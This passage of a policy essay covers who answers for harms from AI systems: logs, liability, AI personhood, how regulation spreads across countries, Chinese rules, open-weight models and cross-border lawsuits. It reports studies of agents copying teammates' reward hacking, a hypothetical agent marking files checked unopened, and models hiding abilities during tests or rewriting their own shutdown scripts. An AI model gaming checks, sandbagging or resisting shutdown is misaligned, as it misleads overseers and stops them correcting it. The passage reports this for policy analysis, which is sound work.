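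Criminals would remove or fake their agents' identifiers. Banks and shops could refuse agents without a valid one, which would make identifiers useful even without a law requiring them. Logs raise a harder problem, because a full record of a personal agent's work also exposes its user's private life. Keeping detailed logs only for payments, contracts and other risky actions would be a reasonable compromise.

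### When agents learn from one another

Someone who reads the log of only one agent's actions may not be able to tell where a fault began. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by cheating. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

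Suppose a company connects 50 AI agents from three developers to check its accounts. One agent marks a file as checked without opening it, others copy this behavior, and the company publishes false figures. The developer of the first agent can say that the agent's own mistake was trivial, while the developer of the last agent can say that it behaved well in every test when tested alone.

The company that connected the agents seems the best party to hold responsible, because no developer could test that combination. But the company may also have a defence, because ordinary supervision might not have been enough. Vaid found that rejecting a cheat gave little protection against its spread. Responsibility would then depend on whether the company had tested the agents as a group before trusting them with its accounts.

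Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts draw a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems influenced one another. For each AI system, the court would examine what goals it pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as evidence of what its builders and users chose. In the accounting example, the graph might show that the company had let every agent read the others' work but never had anyone open the files. The judge would still need another way to decide how to divide the damages.

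### Whether an AI should be a legal person

Some scholars would make the AI itself answerable. The law already treats companies as persons that can own property and be sued, and Mukherjee and Chang recall that a Roman slave could trade with a fund called a *peculium*, which limited how much creditors could claim from the master. An AI with its own fund or insurance could pay victims without anyone having to prove which human was at fault. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies could grant AI systems selected rights and duties without deciding whether the systems are conscious. This could, for example, give someone harmed by a contract a target to sanction. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) goes further, arguing that the right to own property and make contracts would give very capable AI systems a reason to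 cooperate with people.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) reply in *Of, For, and By the People* that people would use artificial persons to escape their own liability. A company could give an agent a fund of $10,000 and let it take risks that might cost strangers $1 million. Companies can abuse limited liability in the same way, but courts can punish their directors. Losing money may not deter an AI. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI personhood.

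The opponents have the better case for now. Compulsory insurance could provide the same fund while leaving a human or a company answerable for the rest. The chatbot case *Moffatt* also shows how readily a business will blame its software if it can. The argument about cooperation concerns systems with interests of their own, and would need a separate answer if such systems existed.

Legislators can also create a clear defendant by licensing the company behind the AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, under which such a company would count as a health care provider with duties to its patients. But if the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically get a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions of the bill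 failed in Idaho and Iowa.

### What a court or an auditor would need to see

| Question | Records that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Which system acted? | The exact version, its settings and its instructions at the time |
| What information did it have? | Its inputs, including messages from other agents |
| Could the reviewer have caught the error? | What the screen showed and when, the reviewer's workload and authority, and any earlier judgement |
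| Who allowed the system to act? | The user's permissions, spending limits and the name of the accountable person |
| Who knew about the problem? | Earlier failures, complaints and overruled outputs, and who received the reports |

Utah's draft law would require hospitals to keep a record for every AI tool that includes which version is running, who must review its output and who is told about failures. Hospitals would also have to find out how a predictive tool works before using it. That may become harder. Nonalgorithmic reports that from 28 December 2026 a federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how such tools were built and how well they perform.

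Partial records can also unfairly shift blame onto the human reviewer. A log showing that a nurse spent four seconds on a patient makes the nurse look careless unless it also shows that 60 other alarms went off in the same hour. Hospitals should therefore record the conditions of the review as carefully as the reviewer's decision.

Access to the records matters as much as their content, since the company that holds them is often the one under suspicion. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A customer whose AI agent did all the reading and clicking will have no such record unless the supplier has to hand over the log.

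## Whether one country's rules hold when others do not adopt them

A law can make a supplier hand over an AI system's logs only if the supplier is within the law's jurisdiction. The hospital's alarm depends on a developer in one foreign country and servers in another, and perhaps neither country has such a law. How much the hospital's own government can achieve alone depends on how developers and other governments react.

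When one country adopts strict rules and others do not, its rules may weaken or spread. In a race to the bottom, developers and investors move to wherever the rules are weakest, and stricter countries relax their own rules to win back the lost business. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described the opposite result in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Companies that want to sell in a large, strict market often follow its rules everywhere because making one compliant product is cheaper than making several versions.

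### What each prediction requires

A race to the bottom requires rules burdensome enough that companies would relocate to avoid them, and most current duties for frontier developers are not that burdensome. A moderately deep audit might cost $1 million a year, and no developer would move thousands of staff abroad to save that. A licence that delayed every new model by six months would give them a much stronger reason to leave.

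The threat of relocation weakens a country's rules only if moving would free a company from them. A developer that moved from Paris to Dubai would still have to comply with the EU's AI Act in order to sell to French hospitals, because the Act applies to sales. Companies can escape rules on training by moving, so a country that limited training runs on its own territory could lose the data centres and then import the models anyway. Governments also have to want the investment enough to compete for it, and most do.

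Bradford says the Brussels effect requires a large market, regulators who can enforce strict rules, and a target that can't easily move, such as consumers. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and the European Commission can now fine developers of general-purpose models, a power it gained only a few months ago. Bradford's last condition, that companies find it impractical to make separate versions for different markets, is the doubtful one for AI.

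Suppose meeting a strict market's rules costs a developer $50 million a year, and maintaining a separate version for that market costs another $30 million. The table shows the yearly cost of each choice in three cases.

| Case | Strict version everywhere | Two versions | Leave the strict market |
|---|---|---|---|
| The market yields $500 million in profit; the strict version loses $10 million elsewhere | $60 million | $80 million | $500 million |
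| The market yields $500 million; the strict version loses $200 million elsewhere | $250 million | $80 million | $500 million |
| The market yields $20 million; the strict version loses $10 million elsewhere | $60 million | $80 million | $20 million |

When one country adopts rules that others do not, the rules may spread, apply only within that country, or lead the developer to leave. A written safety framework will usually spread, because a company loses almost nothing by using the same document everywhere. A filter on what a model may say will often apply only in the country that requires it, since the company can switch it on according to the user's location. A small country with demanding rules may lose access to the product.

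Even when a rule spreads like this, the power to enforce it does not spread with it. A hospital in Nairobi might get the same alarm as one in Berlin, but Kenyan officials could not fine the developer under European law if the alarm was faulty. The developer could also later remove the features required by European law from the Kenyan version.

### Convergence between American states and the EU

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares nine texts on frontier AI: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine require a developer to write a safety framework, assess a model's risks, reduce them, and publish the framework, possibly with redactions.

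CSIS thinks the Brussels effect probably doesn't explain why the state bills resemble the EU's rules. The computing threshold in most of the state bills came from an order President Biden signed in 2023, and European negotiators used it as a benchmark too. Many of the same people then worked on several of the texts. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported a California bill and later chaired a working group on the EU's code. Largely the same companies commented on all of the texts, while people from the Global South were absent.

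The nine texts share many advisers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent texts would be. The four duties are also the ones that survived negotiation. California's first bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but none of the newer state bills CSIS compared includes this. New York removed a duty to hold back models that were too risky, and both states dropped compulsory outside evaluation. Under pressure from lobbying, legislators therefore converged on something close to what the leading companies had already promised, and no developer had to move abroad to get this result.

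The EU and American texts still differ in scope. By May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had estimated that three models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and about fifteen took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's strictest duties would apply to all of them, but the usual American threshold would cover only the first three. If a model causes a single death, a developer that signed the EU's code has ten days to report it. The American definitions of catastrophic risk start at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A fault that killed patients one at a time in different hospitals could therefore become known much sooner in Europe.

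California's influence is easiest to see inside the United States, where New York and Illinois followed its law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices to matter abroad too, because other governments will also have to decide which companies to cover and how much detail to demand from them. So far, the evidence for this forecast comes from two other American states. One advantage California has over Brussels is that several leading developers have their headquarters in the state, so its courts can reach their staff, records and money directly.

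### What Chinese law requires

China's binding rules mostly concern what AI services show to the Chinese public. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, providers must use lawful training data and keep out banned content. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not help a foreign hospital that uses a Chinese model.

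China's newer rules are narrower. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this year's stricter enforcement to labelling requirements for AI-generated content and to rules for particular sectors. A regulation on AI companions took effect in July. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that its final text strengthened protections for children but was generally easier on companies than the draft. For instance, the draft would have required a human to take over when a user seemed suicidal, but the final version imposes a softer duty.

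Chinese officials discuss the same dangers that worry American and European regulators. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts or hid their abilities during tests. The framework is guidance, however, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that the authorities still concentrate on information security and content, and that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as compliance. If that is right, these laboratories will do roughly what their regulators require, which does not yet include much about catastrophic risk.

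| Duty | California and the EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework for severe risks | Yes | Guidance only |
| Assess a model's risks | Yes | Yes for many public services, but mainly for content |
| Reduce those risks | Yes | Yes for banned content; mostly guidance for loss of control |
| Publish the framework | Yes, possibly with redactions | No general duty |

On 3 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek voluntarily published a policy that covers many of the same subjects. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a 12-page summary that deals with cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full safety analyses. Still, a leading Chinese company has now adopted the practice of writing a safety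 framework without a treaty.

### Signs of erosion

Developers already vary their products by region. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the service there. ChatGPT returned about a month later with an age check for Italians and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data. In 2024 Meta withheld its new multimodal Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, but kept selling its other products there.

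Governments can withhold products too. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not American citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A foreign hospital that relied on one of these models could have lost access even if no one in its own country had broken a rule.

The EU delayed its rules on high-risk systems partly because standards were late, but the Commission also wanted to cut costs for business and make Europe more competitive. The EU did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mostly on foreign companies. This suggests that European leaders worried less about losing frontier developers than about complaints from their own businesses.

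In the United States, the federal government has tried to stop states from making their own rules. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March the White House (2026) asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, calling it "an inherently interstate phenomenon". Congress has been reluctant. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that senators voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have blocked only state laws on model development, for three years, and replaced them with similar federal duties.

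Pre-emption of this kind would protect more people if the federal law were as strict as California's. The danger is that Congress blocks the state laws and replaces them with something weaker, or with nothing. Recent proposals lean towards stronger rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that a revised FRONTIER Act would set a federal floor, which normally means a minimum that states can exceed. The same week, a report for California's governor called for emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap AI self-improvement.

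### What still binds once the weights are public

A developer can change or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but can't recall one that people have downloaded. TC260 warns that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy.

Open-weight models are also close behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 93 days and Amazon's Ergo by 177. Mozilla, which favours open models, used different data in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and put the general gap at about four months. The gap for a particular dangerous ability could be longer or shorter. But if closed developers block a dangerous ability that their models gain in January, an open model might offer it by May.

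Raschka's figures also show that the United States could do little about this alone. If it stopped American companies from releasing weights, the gap would stay at 93 days, because Kimi is Chinese. If China did the same and the United States did not, the best remaining open model might be Ergo, and the gap would grow to about six months. Neither government has taken this step. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban and decided against it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government has not decided how to balance openness with control, citing a July speech in which Xi Jinping called for both.

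DeepSeek's policy is a serious attempt to deal with the problem before release. The company will approve open weights separately from its online service, and will first test the model without the filters that run on its servers. This matters because a model can behave worse without safeguards. In an evaluation by the organisation Concordia AI, reported by ChinaTechNews, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's safeguards on and in 40% with them off.

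The policy sorts models into three tiers for each type of danger. A model weaker than the best available open model is L1 and can be released under standard procedures. A model that matches or beats the best open model is L2 and needs extra safeguards and approval from an ethics committee. A model that reaches the level of the leading closed models is L3, and DeepSeek can release its weights only after documenting a margin of safety.

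These tiers are weak because they depend on what other companies have done. Suppose DeepSeek holds back an L2 model and a careless rival then releases a slightly stronger one. DeepSeek's model would become L1, although it would be no safer than before. One can argue that a second dangerous model adds little harm once the first is public, but this rule also lets the least careful open-weight developer in the world lower the bar for the others. The committee may not resist this very hard, since its members come from the company's own teams and outside experts join only when necessary, according to Liu (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*.

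| Duty | What happens after the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Test and document the model | Works if the law can reach the developer before release |
| Filter requests, repair faults or withdraw the model | Fails for copies that other people run |
| Report incidents | Works poorly, because the developer sees little of how people use the model |
| Compensate victims | Possible in law, but victims may not be able to prove which model was involved |
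| Rules for hospitals, employers and other deployers | Unchanged |

The last row covers most everyday uses. A hospital that runs an open-weight alarm on its own computers must still obey medical law. The hospital may even be better off, because it can keep the version it tested and let an auditor inspect the weights. Open weights mainly defeat rules aimed at someone willing to break the law.

### Suing a developer in another country

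If the patient's family won a case at home against a developer with no property there, they would have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 exists for this purpose. It has been in force between the EU and Ukraine since 2023 and for the United Kingdom since 2025. By 2025 the United States had signed but not ratified it, and China had not signed it.

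The convention might not help even between member countries. For a death or physical injury, its main rule covers a judgment only if the act or omission that directly caused the harm happened in the court's country. The developer could argue that any mistake happened at home, where it trained the model. The family could reply that the relevant act was supplying a faulty alarm to their hospital. The judgment could also qualify in other ways, for example if the developer argued its case in that court without objecting to the court's authority. The convention also lets courts refuse to enforce punitive damages, which would weaken Weil's proposal across borders. It does not cover regulators' fines.

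Although the United States has not ratified the relevant treaty, most states have laws under which their courts enforce foreign money judgments if the foreign court had proper jurisdiction and followed fair procedures. Chinese courts rely on treaties or reciprocity, which is harder to predict.

The family could also sue where the developer is based, but the court might dismiss the case and leave them to sue at home. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the US Supreme Court let a judge dismiss a claim against American manufacturers over a plane crash in Scotland that killed Scottish passengers, because Scotland was the more appropriate place for a trial.

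These obstacles can make a good claim not worth bringing. Suppose the claim is worth $1 million, the family has a 50% chance of winning and a 30% chance of collecting if it wins, and the case costs $200,000. The expected payment is $150,000, which is less than the cost of the case, so a lawyer would advise against suing. If the chance of collecting rose to 90%, the expected payment would be $450,000 and suing would be worthwhile.

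A government can raise the chance that people harmed by foreign products are compensated, without other countries' agreement, by making sure there is somebody local to sue. Under the EU's new product liability directive, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A government could also require foreign suppliers to carry insurance that pays out locally.

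The hospital can protect itself by putting an arbitration clause in its contract with the developer. The United States and China both belong to a 1958 convention under which courts enforce arbitration awards from other member countries. The family couldn't use the clause because they didn't sign the contract, but the hospital could compensate them and then recover the money from the developer through arbitration. A small hospital would need its ministry to negotiate the clause.

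### What a government can do without a court

Fines work poorly against a company with nothing to lose in the country that imposes them. Data protection authorities in France, Italy and Greece each fined the American face-recognition company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority added €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview said it had no customers or place of business in the EU. The privacy group noyb complained in 2025 that the company was largely ignoring the fines. A frontier developer with thousands of European business customers would find it much harder to ignore them.

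Governments can also act against local companies that help a foreign product reach its users. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the model's weights.

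Any government can set conditions through procurement. A health ministry, for example, can refuse to buy any alarm that comes without an audit report. A country's bargaining power depends on its size. One that provides 0.1% of a developer's revenue will probably have to accept the standard terms. Ten such countries buying together would provide 1%, or $500 million for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

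Cloud providers could check who rents large amounts of computing power and cut off developers that break the rules. California's first frontier bill would have required such checks, but the newer state bills that CSIS compared do not. The United States would hold most of this power because the largest cloud companies are based there. Another government could order data centres in its territory to refuse a customer, but the customer could rent from another country.

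**Chip exports** give leverage to a few suppliers, including the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan, but this leverage currently does little for accountability. An export ban gives a developer a reason to behave better only if better behaviour would end the ban, and the United States uses its controls largely to preserve its lead. TC260 lists such controls as a risk to China's supply of chips and software. Several people in China told Asia Society that the controls also harm safety by leaving laboratories with less computing power for tests. Companies that want more chips have an interest in making that argument, but it is plausible for a laboratory that must choose between testing its current model and training the next one.

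### Which tools need agreement

| Tool | Who has to act | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deployers and public purchasing | One government of any size | Suppliers refuse the terms and hospitals have no good alternative |
| Published frameworks and audits | The developer's home government, or a market as large as the EU | A major developer leaves the EU, or Congress blocks state laws without replacing them |
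| Liability and compulsory insurance | One government, if there is a local defendant or insurer; otherwise the developer's home courts too | A foreign victim wins against a frontier developer and either collects the money or fails to |
| Certification across borders | A few governments that trust one another's laboratories | Developers ignore the certificates, or the United States and China start recognising them |
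| Pressure through chip exports | A few supplier countries | China makes enough competitive chips, or training needs far fewer of them |
| Limits on training or releasing the most dangerous models | The United States and China | Open-weight models fall well behind, or either country adopts strict limits alone |

The table omits company commitments because they need no government, although they last only as long as the company is willing to keep them. For most of the tools, one government or a small group of governments can make a useful start. That is reassuring for the hospital, whose problem is an ordinary faulty product, but much less so for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since a single public copy could be enough to provide that help.

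The gap between open and closed models is the easiest of these conditions to track. If it grew from three months to two years, rules for closed developers would give governments time to prepare for each new danger, and an agreement with China on releasing weights would be less urgent. If the gap disappeared, American and European rules would have little effect on what a determined criminal could do. An early test on the Chinese side will be whether DeepSeek keeps the weights of its first L3 model private while its rivals may be releasing theirs.
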